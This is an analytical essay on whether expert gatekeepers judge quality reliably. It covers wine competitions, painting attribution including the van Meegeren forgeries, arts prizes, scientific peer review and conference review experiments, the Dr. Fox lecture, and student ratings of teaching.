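| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | Gold |
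| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | Gold |

A shopper can't tell much from a silver sticker without knowing who awarded it. But different thresholds alone would not make gold medals unrelated across competitions, because if every competition ranked wines in the same order, a wine that won gold at the strictest would win gold at all the others too.

De Nicolò and Dubois propose adjusting each judge's scores to the same average and spread, and giving different medals only to wines whose scores differ by more than chance would explain. The adjustment would correct for harsh and lenient judges, and the medal rule would stop a wine scoring 89 from losing out to an indistinguishable wine scoring 90. Neither would make judges more consistent when they score the same wine twice. Medals matter to producers because winning wines in French competitions sell for about 13% more.

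### Winemakers and other judges

Three quarters of the tasters in the Australian study were winemakers, so people who make wine can be inconsistent judges too. But the results were not broken down by profession, and direct comparisons between winemakers and other tasters are hard to find.

Grohmann, Joy and Peña (2018), in *Wine Quality and Sensory Assessments*, came close to comparing people who make wine with wine professionals who don't. They served the same seven red wines twice to a panel of 14 in British Columbia, mostly winemakers and winery staff, and to a panel of eight sommeliers, educators and journalists in Montreal. The panels' average scores for overall quality did not differ significantly. The Montreal panel noticed more bitterness, acidity and oak. It also reported more off-flavours, but marked wines down less for them than the winery panel did.

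One would expect this if winemakers spend their days looking for faults. But the panels also came from regions with different training traditions, and there were only 22 people. Equal averages don't show equal skill, because a panel that scored at random could have the same average as a panel of perfect judges. Grohmann and colleagues found that the panels disagreed about one wine, a sweetish Californian red that many critics disliked and the winery panel rated much higher.

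Making wine may even make people worse at judging it. Winemakers taste their own region's wines so often that they can get used to them, which the trade calls a "cellar palate". A fault present in every barrel may start to taste normal.

### Price, preference and what tasters can detect

In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) compared wine prices with 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings, in which people knew neither the wine nor its price. People without wine training enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Among people with training, the researchers found signs that this negative relationship disappeared, and possibly reversed.

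This could mean that training helps people notice quality, or that it teaches them to like the style of expensive wine. Price can't settle which, because it also depends on land, scarcity and reputation. Ordinary drinkers also differ a great deal in which wines they like. The sensory scientist Hildegarde Heymann said that each of the 27 wines in a study of a State Fair competition had consumers who liked it, according to UC Davis' *Study compares wine preferences, perceptions* (2014).

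Tasters do better on questions with a definite answer. In a triangle test, the taster gets three glasses, two of them identical, and must pick the odd one out. Someone guessing will be right a third of the time, and will get at least eight out of twelve right only about 2% of the time. In a 1997 study, Bende and Nordin found that professional wine tasters were no better than other people at detecting faint smells but were better at telling smells apart and naming them, apparently because they had learned what to attend to.

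Heymann told the Los Angeles Times that competition judges lack the sensory training needed for repeatable results. The trained assessors used in food research rate individual attributes, such as bitterness, and practise until they can repeat their ratings. A competition judge has to weigh all such attributes against one another and give each wine a single score, for dozens of wines in a row.

### How experts attribute a painting

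Whether Vermeer painted a picture is a question of fact, unlike whether a wine deserves 90 points, which depends on taste. Specialists try to establish who painted a picture by examining its appearance, ownership history and materials.

A specialist who relies on her eye compares a painting's drawing, brushwork and composition with those of works already accepted as the artist's. In the nineteenth century, Giovanni Morelli recommended looking at ears and fingernails, because painters tend to paint these from habit and imitators give them less attention. Ownership history, or provenance, comes from inventories, letters and sale catalogues. It often has gaps, and an old record of "a Holy Family by Raphael" may refer to another version. Records can also be false. In the 1990s, the British con man John Drewe slipped invented documents into museum archives to support modern fakes.

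Laboratory tests can show what lies beneath a painting's surface and identify materials that weren't available when the artist was alive. Prussian blue dates from the early eighteenth century, so it can't be part of Vermeer's original paint, though a later restorer could have added it. Such tests are better at ruling an artist out than at confirming an attribution, since a pupil in Rembrandt's studio, for example, used the same canvas and pigments as Rembrandt.

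### Bredius and the false Vermeer

In 1937, the Dutch scholar Abraham Bredius examined an unknown painting of Christ at supper in Emmaus. He was 82, a former director of the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague, and a leading authority on Dutch art. In the *Burlington Magazine*, he called the painting "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam then bought it for more than half a million guilders.

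The painter was Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist who had prepared for the tests he expected. He painted on a seventeenth-century canvas and used pigments available to Vermeer. Oil paint takes decades to harden fully, so experts rubbed paintings with alcohol to detect new paint. Van Meegeren mixed his pigments with a synthetic resin and baked the picture, which made the paint hard enough to pass this test.

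Van Meegeren also painted the kind of picture some scholars hoped to find. Few early Vermeers survive, and one of them is a large religious scene. Some historians suspected that Vermeer had painted others under Italian influence, and van Meegeren's composition recalled Caravaggio. Bredius could therefore have taken the picture's differences from Vermeer's familiar interiors as evidence of a missing early phase. But representatives of the dealer Joseph Duveen saw the picture that year and cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake".

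After the museum hung the forgery, it became part of the standard for judging other supposed Vermeers. Van Meegeren's later "Vermeers" could look right because they resembled the Emmaus. He might never have been caught if one of them had not gone to Hermann Göring. The Dutch authorities arrested him in 1945 for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing to forgery. To prove it, he painted another picture in Vermeer's style under guard. Chemists later found the resin in his paintings.

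A few people still insisted that the Emmaus was genuine, until Bernard Keisch dated its white lead in 1968. Lead ore contains radium, which slowly turns into a radioactive form of lead called lead-210. In the ore, the two give off equal amounts of radioactivity. Smelting removes most of the radium, and the surplus lead-210 then halves about every 22 years:

surplus now = surplus at the start × (1/2)^(age in years / 22)

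In the Emmaus, Keisch measured about 8.5 decays per minute per gram of white lead from lead-210 and 0.8 from radium, a surplus of 7.7. If the paint were 300 years old, the surplus would have halved 13.6 times from a starting value of about 98,000, far higher than any plausible ore would produce. In Vermeer's *The Lacemaker*, the corresponding figures were 1.5 and 1.4, as expected of old paint.

### When the laboratory changes an attribution

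Bredius was luckier with *Saul and David*, which he bought in 1898 as a Rembrandt and left to the Mauritshuis. Horst Gerson rejected it in 1969, and many other scholars came to agree. In a long technical study that began in 2007, the museum found that someone in the nineteenth century had cut up the canvas and later put it back together with added pieces. A scanner that maps chemical elements by their X-ray signals also showed a curtain between the two figures, hidden under thick brown overpaint. After cleaning the picture, the museum attributed it to Rembrandt again in 2015.

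Gerson had therefore been judging a restorer's work along with the painter's. His doubts may have been reasonable given what he could see.

Specialists can also agree about a painting's materials but disagree about who painted it. In 2022, the National Gallery of Art in Washington attributed *Girl with a Flute* to an associate of Vermeer after a technical study, partly because its paint was coarser than Vermeer's. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam still exhibited it as a Vermeer the following year.

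We can't estimate how often authenticators are right from famous mistakes and corrections, and there are few controlled tests of them. In a related 2011 study, Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner showed students pairs of abstract paintings, one by a recognised artist and one by a child or an animal, and asked which was better. The students chose the artist's work more often than chance would predict, even when the labels were swapped. Art students, who presumably painted more, did no better than the others. But this task was easier than detecting forgeries, because forgers study the artists they imitate, and the children and animals weren't trying to imitate the artists.

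Companies now sell AI attributions of paintings. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the Swiss company Art Recognition had estimated a probability of about 86% that Caravaggio painted a version of *The Lute Player*. Sotheby's had sold the picture in 2001 without attributing it to him. The company's analysis also counted against Caravaggio having painted another version, which some scholars had favoured.

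Such a figure depends on the examples that experts chose to train the program. A program trained on the paintings accepted as Vermeers in 1940 would have learned some of van Meegeren's habits as Vermeer's. Different programs may also measure different things. In 2023, British researchers reported a 97% match between the Madonna's face in a painting called the de Brécy Tondo and a Madonna's face painted by Raphael, while Art Recognition gave an 85% probability that Raphael had not painted the Tondo. Both results could be correct, because a good copy of a Raphael face should match the original.

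### What judges can learn from feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed that people can develop reliable intuitions if the things they judge follow regular patterns and they get enough good feedback to learn those patterns. Weather forecasters, for instance, find out the next day whether it rained, and their stated chances of rain tend to match how often it rains.

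Wine judges don't find out whether they were right about a wine's overall quality, because no later event shows that it deserved a silver medal. Organisers can tell judges how often they repeated their own scores, as the State Fair's tests allowed, and how far they were from the rest of the panel. But a judge who learns from the panel's scores may only learn to agree with them. For narrower skills, such as detecting cork taint, a laboratory can supply the right answer while the judge still remembers the taste.

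Attributions have right answers, but art authenticators may get them too late to learn from them. Eight years passed between Bredius's article and van Meegeren's confession, and 46 between Gerson's rejection of *Saul and David* and its reattribution to Rembrandt. Feedback is also selective, because people investigate pictures that somebody already doubts. An expert therefore hears about the clumsy fakes she accepted but may never hear about the good ones, and she may go on using those to judge other pictures. Museums could give authenticators practice with faster feedback by mixing well-documented originals with good copies, hiding the labels, and revealing the answer after each attempt.

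## Do critics and editors pick out the work that lasts?

One way to test critics, editors and prize juries is to check whether the work they choose lasts. If they judge well, the novels they praise should still be in print decades later, and researchers should cite accepted papers more often than rejected ones. Hume used this kind of test when he pointed to the survival of Homer's poems.

Two explanations come up repeatedly in this research, and both can be true. One is that gatekeepers, the people who decide what to publish or honour, filter out weak work well but rank strong work badly. The other is that their verdicts partly cause the success that seems to confirm them, since bookshops put prizewinners in the window and doctors are more likely to read *The Lancet* than an obscure journal.

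### Oscars and the Booker Prize

Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, compared the Oscars for best picture from 1950 to 1980 with three lists of the greatest films, all drawn up in the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy chose a film other than the one now considered the year's best. *The Greatest Show on Earth* won for 1952 and appears on none of the lists. *Singin' in the Rain*, from the same year, appears on all three, but the Academy did not nominate it for best picture.

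Ginsburgh concludes that awards are bad predictors of lasting quality, but the Academy did much better than chance. It chose the later favourite in 13 of the 31 years. Choosing at random from five nominees a year would have picked the favourite about six times, even if it was always nominated. However, the Oscars may have influenced the later lists. Ginsburgh saw no reason why such old awards should sway the people who made the lists, but an Oscar helps to keep a film on television.

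Ginsburgh took the novels that won or were shortlisted for the Booker Prize between 1969 and 1982 and counted the editions published 11 to 20 years later. The winner had more editions than any of its shortlisted rivals in three of 14 cases, tied in two and fell behind in nine. Each shortlist had about five books, so a random choice would also have come out ahead about three times. The juries evidently could not tell which of their finalists would last. They may still have chosen good shortlists, but Ginsburgh did not compare these with novels that missed the shortlist. He suggests that juries could name five nominees without ranking them.

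### A lucky draw at the piano

In the final of Belgium's Queen Elisabeth piano competition, twelve pianists play, two each evening, in an order drawn at random. One of the pieces is a new concerto that neither they nor the jury knew beforehand. Pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, tended to rank lower. Ginsburgh suggests that the judges became less severe as they got used to the concerto. Because the order was unrelated to talent, part of the ranking was luck.

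In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used the draw to test whether a pianist's rank affects her career. Among 132 finalists from 1952 to 1991, those who ranked higher later had more recordings in catalogues and better ratings from critics. This could mean that the jury had recognised talent or that a high rank had itself helped their careers. But pianists who drew an unlucky slot were, on average, as talented as the others, so if they had worse careers, their lower rank must have been the cause. The data suggest that a lower rank did hurt their careers. By this method, each higher place in the ranking added about 2.4 points to a pianist's rating on the critics' 48-point scale.

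A simple comparison of ranks with ratings gives only 1.5 points per place. If higher-ranked finalists had also had more of the talent that critics recognised later, this figure should have been the larger of the two, because it would have included the effect of talent as well as that of rank. The data therefore show no sign that the jury ranked the finalists by talent, but the estimates are too rough to rule it out. The 2.4 estimate may also be too high, because the method assumed that gender, like the draw, affected careers only through rank. Women ranked lower on average, and their careers may have suffered for reasons other than rank.

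### Eight versions of the same market

Later success is itself partly luck, as a 2006 experiment showed. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

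The same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. Songs that were popular with people who chose independently rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made other people's choices easier to notice, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

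This limits how well anyone can predict success. Suppose the songs' success in any two worlds correlated at 0.5. By the formula used earlier for teachers' marks, even someone who knew exactly how good each song was could not reach a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71, with success in one world. A critic who praised a forgotten novel may therefore have been right about it. But the experiment can't show whether critics have better taste than the public, because its measure of quality was popularity among people who chose independently.

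*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A prize may similarly bring readers to a book without making them like it. *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the popularity counts shown for the songs. Most songs with falsely high counts then became popular, although some of the best songs recovered from falsely low ones.

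False praise may last longer than false criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen comments on a website an initial upvote or downvote. Comments that started with an upvote attracted more upvotes, but other users roughly cancelled out the initial downvotes. Those users could still see the downvoted comments, whereas nobody can correct an editor's mistaken rejection of a manuscript until it appears somewhere else.

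### Manuscripts that leading journals rejected

Siler, Lee and Bero studied 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. They compared the citations of accepted papers with those of rejected papers that other journals eventually published (Bloom, *Peer review and gatekeeping*, 2014). The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Siler called this "shocking" (Legally Sociable, *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals*, 2014).

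It is less shocking than it sounds, because such journals reject nearly everything. If they accepted 6% of submissions by lottery, they would miss all 14 papers about 42% of the time. But editors should do better than a lottery. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, editors whose judgements correlated at only 0.3 with later citations would accept about a fifth of papers as highly cited as these, and miss all 14 only about 5% of the time. The editors may have had other reasons to reject some of them, such as thinking they belonged in a specialist journal. Self-confirming verdicts can't explain this result, because publication in *The Lancet* helps a paper attract citations, and these 14 overtook the accepted papers without that help.

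On average, though, the editors' decisions did partly reflect quality. Among the rejected papers that were later published, those the editors had rejected without review received fewer citations than those they had sent to reviewers. Readers could not know which papers the editors had sent out, so they could not have been following the editors' opinion. Some of the difference may still come from authors who were discouraged by a rejection without review and tried less prestigious journals next.

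Comparing papers within the same journal deals with that problem. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected papers with the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected papers received about 40% as many citations on average. Editors or reviewers at the first journal had apparently noticed a weakness that those at the second missed or were willing to accept.

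An author's identity may also influence reviewers. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes how Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors from obscure institutions. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the articles were resubmissions. Nine of the articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". But a journal that rejects 80% of submissions would reject about seven out of nine if it chose at random. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles with the original names, so they could not tell whether the rejections came from prejudice against the invented authors or from inconsistent reviewing.

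### Two committees for the same papers

In machine learning, researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43 (26%).

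Each committee rejected about 82% of the papers that the other rejected, but accepted only about half of those that the other accepted. This gap comes from the high rejection rate and doesn't show that committees are better at spotting weak papers. They rejected about 74% of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have agreed on 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances. After correcting for this, the committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement on both.

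A better test is to vary how selective the committees are. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, or 27% without the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Committees also chose some papers for special presentations and marked others as borderline, so the researchers could compare several cutoffs.

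| Papers counted as accepted | Share of all papers | Share that the other committee also accepted | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special presentations only | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| All accepted except borderline ones | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| All accepted | 23% | 49% | 35% |
| All accepted plus borderline rejections | 34% | 57% | 35% |

The committees agreed much less about the very best papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. This fits the view that gatekeepers filter better than they rank, but any noisy score gives less repeatable results as the cutoff gets stricter. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59, so we would expect about seven papers in common if the scores followed bell curves. Noise therefore explains much of the drop but perhaps not all of it. The people choosing the presentations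 also considered how many attendees a paper would interest.

When organisers asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed, 48% of the time they answered that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45% of answers they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

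The 2014 and 2021 experiments are still the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change a conference's decisions, according to Feilian Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026). Newer estimates rely on simulations fitted to the public reviews of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that fresh reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers ICLR accepted in 2023, but only 47% in the review round for 2027. Arbuzov and his colleagues still expect the weakest papers to be rejected in most cases.

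These estimates differ partly because Huang uses scores given after reviewers have read the authors' replies and discussed the paper, while Arbuzov and colleagues use first-round scores. Discussion makes a paper's reviewers agree more with each other, but it may not make them agree more with another committee reviewing the same paper. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores hardly changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

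### Do higher scores go to the papers that matter?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited its submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which could be due to chance. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

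We would expect part of this difference because the accepted papers' scores are more alike. If scores follow a bell curve and predict citations equally well throughout the range, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three quarters implies about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is lower, but not by much more than chance could explain.

More recent studies disagree about whether reviewers can recognise important papers. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Fan Huang (2026) found almost no relationship between ICLR scores and a measure of how much each paper redirected later research. The measure is based on citation patterns and gives some prize-winning papers low ratings, so it may miss other kinds of importance. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) looked at 126 papers and found that the ten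 with the highest human review scores included five of the 13 most cited, while a random ten would have included about one. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but acceptance at ICLR may have helped those papers get cited.

The NeurIPS papers that two committees reviewed would allow a cleaner test. The conference accepted nearly all papers that either committee recommended, so the accepted papers all got the same boost from appearing there. If the papers that both committees recommended later received more citations than those that only one recommended, the boost could not explain the difference.

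### Gatekeepers who do the work themselves

Peer reviewers usually write papers themselves, while many arts critics don't make films or write novels. But we can't tell which group judges better by comparing NeurIPS with the Booker Prize. NeurIPS reviewers saw papers ranging from poor to excellent, while the Booker results cover only finalists, which may be as hard to tell apart as the entries in a wine competition. Citations may also be easier or harder to predict than new editions.

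The comparison is difficult even within one art form. The Academy's voters make films, and about a quarter of their best-picture winners appear on all three of Ginsburgh's lists, compared with four of the 29 winners chosen by the New York Film Critics Circle. This difference could easily be due to chance. Also, one of the lists was based on votes from more than 1,500 people in the American film community, who may have shared the Academy's taste.

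Music competitions allow a more direct comparison when juries and audiences hear the same finalists. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law studied competitions in which a jury ranks the finalists and the audience votes on a separate prize. Winning the audience prize predicted winning later competitions, but coming first with the jury did not. That could be because musicians who have won a first prize go on to enter fewer competitions, or only harder ones.

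Authors are the producers who know a paper best. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), Su, Collina and colleagues asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML, another machine-learning conference, to rank their own work. Over the following 16 months, the accepted papers that authors ranked highest received 27 citations on average, compared with 14 for those they ranked lowest. When Su and colleagues sorted the papers by reviewers' final scores instead, the highest-scored papers averaged 26 citations and the lowest-scored averaged 18.

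But among accepted papers, the authors' advantage depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other work. Without it, reviewers' scores would predict citations at least as well as authors' rankings. The authors' advantage was clearer among rejected papers, where their favourites averaged 12 citations and their least favourite 6. Sorting by reviewers' scores gave averages of 10 and 9. Authors may have recognised merits that reviewers missed, or they may have promoted their favourites harder. Su and colleagues found similar results after allowing for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online, but these adjustments don't account for promotion in talks and conversations.

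## What do people go by when they cannot check the content?

Unlike the researchers who ranked their own conference papers, people often have to judge a lecture, an explanation or a piece of advice whose content they can't check, because they don't know the subject or don't have time. They may then rely on surface cues, which are features they can notice without checking the content, such as fluency, length or technical wording.

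### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1970, psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference in California heard a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The speaker was an actor who knew nothing about the subject, but the organisers introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had filled a magazine article on game theory with invented terms, contradictions and conclusions that didn't follow. The actor delivered it with jokes and lively gestures for an hour, then took questions for half an hour.

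Eleven people attended Dr. Fox's lecture, and two more groups, of 11 and 33, later watched it on film. According to Significance, everyone in the first group said that he had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said that his material was well organised. Armstrong (1980) writes that none of the 55 people realised that the lecture was nonsense.

Naftulin and his colleagues concluded in 1973 that a lecturer's style can give an audience the illusion of having learned something. But as David Walker points out in ergo's *Editorial*, they never asked whether people had understood the lecture or what they had learned from it. They did ask whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, and listeners could truthfully say that he did. A few written comments suggest that some listeners could not follow the lecture. The forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* quotes one who found it "too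 intellectual a presentation".

The study also had no comparison group. If other audiences had heard the same actor give an equally lively lecture that made sense, they might have rated it much higher. If they had heard the nonsense in a flat voice, they might have rated it just as well out of politeness. The organisers had also vouched for the speaker, so the listeners had more than his charm to go on.

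In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students and also asked whether they had learned anything, a question the original study had left out. The students again liked Dr. Fox, but most said they had learned nothing from him. About 30% felt they had learned something, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of 40 years of research on the lecture. Students who already knew some game theory told the researchers that the content was meaningless, though they still found the speaker entertaining.

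### Changing the style and the content separately

Ware and Reed Williams soon ran a proper experiment, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). The same actor recorded an expressive and a flat version of three lectures on the biochemistry of memory, which covered 26, 14 and 4 teaching points. Irrelevant stories and circular remarks replaced the missing points. Ware and Williams randomly assigned 207 students to watch one of the six recordings, rate it, and take a 26-question test on the material.

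| Teaching points covered | Rating, expressive | Rating, flat | Test score, expressive | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

When the actor was expressive, students' ratings of the lectures with the most and least content did not differ significantly, although students who saw the one with the most content scored three points higher on the test. When his delivery was flat, students rated the lecture with the most content higher than the others. Ware and Williams concluded that an expressive style can hide differences in content.

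The table also shows that students scored higher on the test after expressive lectures, so their ratings were more reasonable than this suggests. Those who saw the expressive lecture with four points did as well as those who saw the flat one with 26, and the two groups gave fairly similar ratings. That is a mistake if they were judging the content, but not if they were judging how much they had learned. Across the six lectures, average ratings correlated at 0.87 with average test scores. In this experiment, expressiveness was a fairly good guide to learning even though it was a surface cue.

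The students may have tried harder on the test after a lively lecture. In a later version, Williams and Ware paid students for correct answers, and the lecturer's expressiveness no longer affected test scores. Students still rated the expressive lecturer well whatever he covered. A 1982 review of 12 such experiments by Philip Abrami and his colleagues found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the reverse was true of content.

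Most of these experiments used videos of about 20 minutes and compared extremes of style that few real lecturers reach. One study came closer to an ordinary course by using a real professor and letting students read about the topic for a week. Strømsø reports that the Dr. Fox effect appeared in only one of that study's four groups, the students who could earn extra credit but had not done the reading.

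### Student ratings of teaching

Universities use student ratings to decide whom to promote, so it matters whether students learn more from the teachers they rate highly. The best evidence comes from courses with many sections, where different teachers cover the same syllabus and all students take the same exam. If students can tell who teaches well, the sections with the highest ratings should have the highest exam scores.

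Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, pooled 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings of the teacher and exam scores. Researchers cited this figure for decades as proof that ratings work. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that the average depended heavily on very small studies. In a study of only ten sections, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Since journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published tend to report large correlations.

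Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23, which fell to about 0.12 after they corrected for this bias. In the 34 studies that controlled for students' prior ability, the corrected correlation was close to zero. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that the higher-rated of two teachers had the better exam results 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a correlation of 0.12.

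An end-of-course exam may also miss what students remember or can build on. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random and requires them all to take the same later courses. In introductory calculus, the teachers divided the marking by question, so none of them could be generous to their own students.

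Students of higher-rated calculus teachers tended to do better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses that built on it (−0.31). The teacher whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings. All the teachers had seen the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some taught closely to it while more experienced ones taught a broader understanding. Students rating a teacher at the end of the course could hardly know which kind they'd had.

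However, the teachers' effects were small. A teacher who was one standard deviation better raised a student's calculus score by about 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.6% of the marks, which makes it hard to rank teachers accurately. Carrell and West report a rank correlation of −0.68 between teachers' effects on calculus and on later courses, but their estimates of how the underlying effects vary imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which could be due to chance. It is uncertain, then, whether the best-liked teachers harm later learning, although higher ratings were associated with worse later learning on all six of the questions they analysed.

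Because teachers' effects on exam scores are small, the low correlations that Uttl and colleagues found are also weaker evidence that students judge teaching badly. In a section of 20 students, chance differences between the students move the average exam score by about 0.22 standard deviations, four times as much as the calculus teachers did. If each of those teachers taught one such section, even a perfect judge's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.23 with the exam results. Students could therefore be fairly good judges even if their ratings had a correlation of around 0.12 with exam results. But a university that relies on their ratings needs evidence that they are good judges, and these studies don't provide it.

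### When learning feels like failing

Students may misjudge teaching because they misjudge their own learning. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and his colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard either to a lecture by an experienced and highly rated instructor or to a class where they worked actively on problems. Both classes had the same content and handouts.

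The students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, those who heard the lecture agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed it, that they had learned a great deal and that the instructor was effective. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the next semester, with almost 150 students in all.

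Deslauriers and colleagues attribute part of this to effort. A student who struggles with a problem notices every point at which she gets stuck, but while listening to a smooth lecture she has no chance to find out what she can't do. The students were using ease as a cue, much as people use confidence when they judge their own test answers. Ease is often a reasonable cue because familiar material usually feels easier, but it misleads students when a teacher has done the difficult part for them.

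Not all students prefer lectures. In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students each attended both kinds of class and felt they learned more from the active one. The researchers suggest that advanced students may judge their learning better, but these students may also have been more used to active classes. In another study, *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Most students in both groups seem to have been satisfied, so a university would notice a problem only by comparing the two kinds of class.

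### What students can report

A student can report that the lecturer was inaudible, skipped three classes or returned essays after the exam without knowing how much she learned. Defenders of student ratings argue that students are good witnesses to such things, and to how clear and organised the teaching was. Students also agree with one another enough for a class average to be stable. According to the educational psychologist Herbert Marsh, reliability is about 0.23 for one student's rating, 0.74 for the average of ten and 0.90 for the average of 25.

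Consistent ratings can still be wrong, since a whole class may be swayed by the same jokes. Studies of the Dr. Fox lectures disagree on whether students can rate a lecturer's organisation separately from how much they like him. When Marsh and Ware reanalysed the original experiments in 1982, they found that expressiveness mainly raised ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content raised ratings of his knowledge. But in 1979, Meier and Feldhusen had used the same lectures with a more detailed questionnaire and found that expressiveness raised every rating, including those unrelated to expressiveness. Content raised only the rating of how well he explained things.

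Even reports of plain facts can be biased. In a 2015 study of an online course, Lillian MacNell and her colleagues had two assistant instructors, a man and a woman, each teach one group under their own name and one under the other's. The instructors returned work to all the groups at the same time. Students rated the instructor's promptness at 4.35 out of 5 when they thought they had a man and 3.55 when they thought they had a woman. Only 43 students took part, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Records of when teachers returned essays would be a better measure of promptness than student ratings.

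### Explanations that sound scientific

Researchers can add a single cue to a written explanation without changing anything else. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to +3. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they imagine someone else's. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the argument.

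The 81 people without training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones when neither mentioned the brain, rating them 0.86 and −0.73 on average. Adding irrelevant neuroscience hardly changed their ratings of the good explanations (0.90) but raised the bad ones to 0.16, which cut the difference by more than half. Students who had just taken a course in cognitive neuroscience were also swayed by it. The 48 experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when they included it.

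The versions with neuroscience were also longer, which might have explained the result. Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins tested this in 2015 and found that length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying. They also asked people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. People usually chose correctly, except when the bad explanation mentioned neuroscience and the good one didn't, so comparing explanations evidently doesn't protect people from a misleading cue.

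Irrelevant information from sciences other than neuroscience also makes explanations more appealing. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor took explanations from six fields and added irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation from biology. People preferred the explanations with the additions. This preference probably comes from a rule that often works, because in most of science, looking at smaller parts has produced better explanations.

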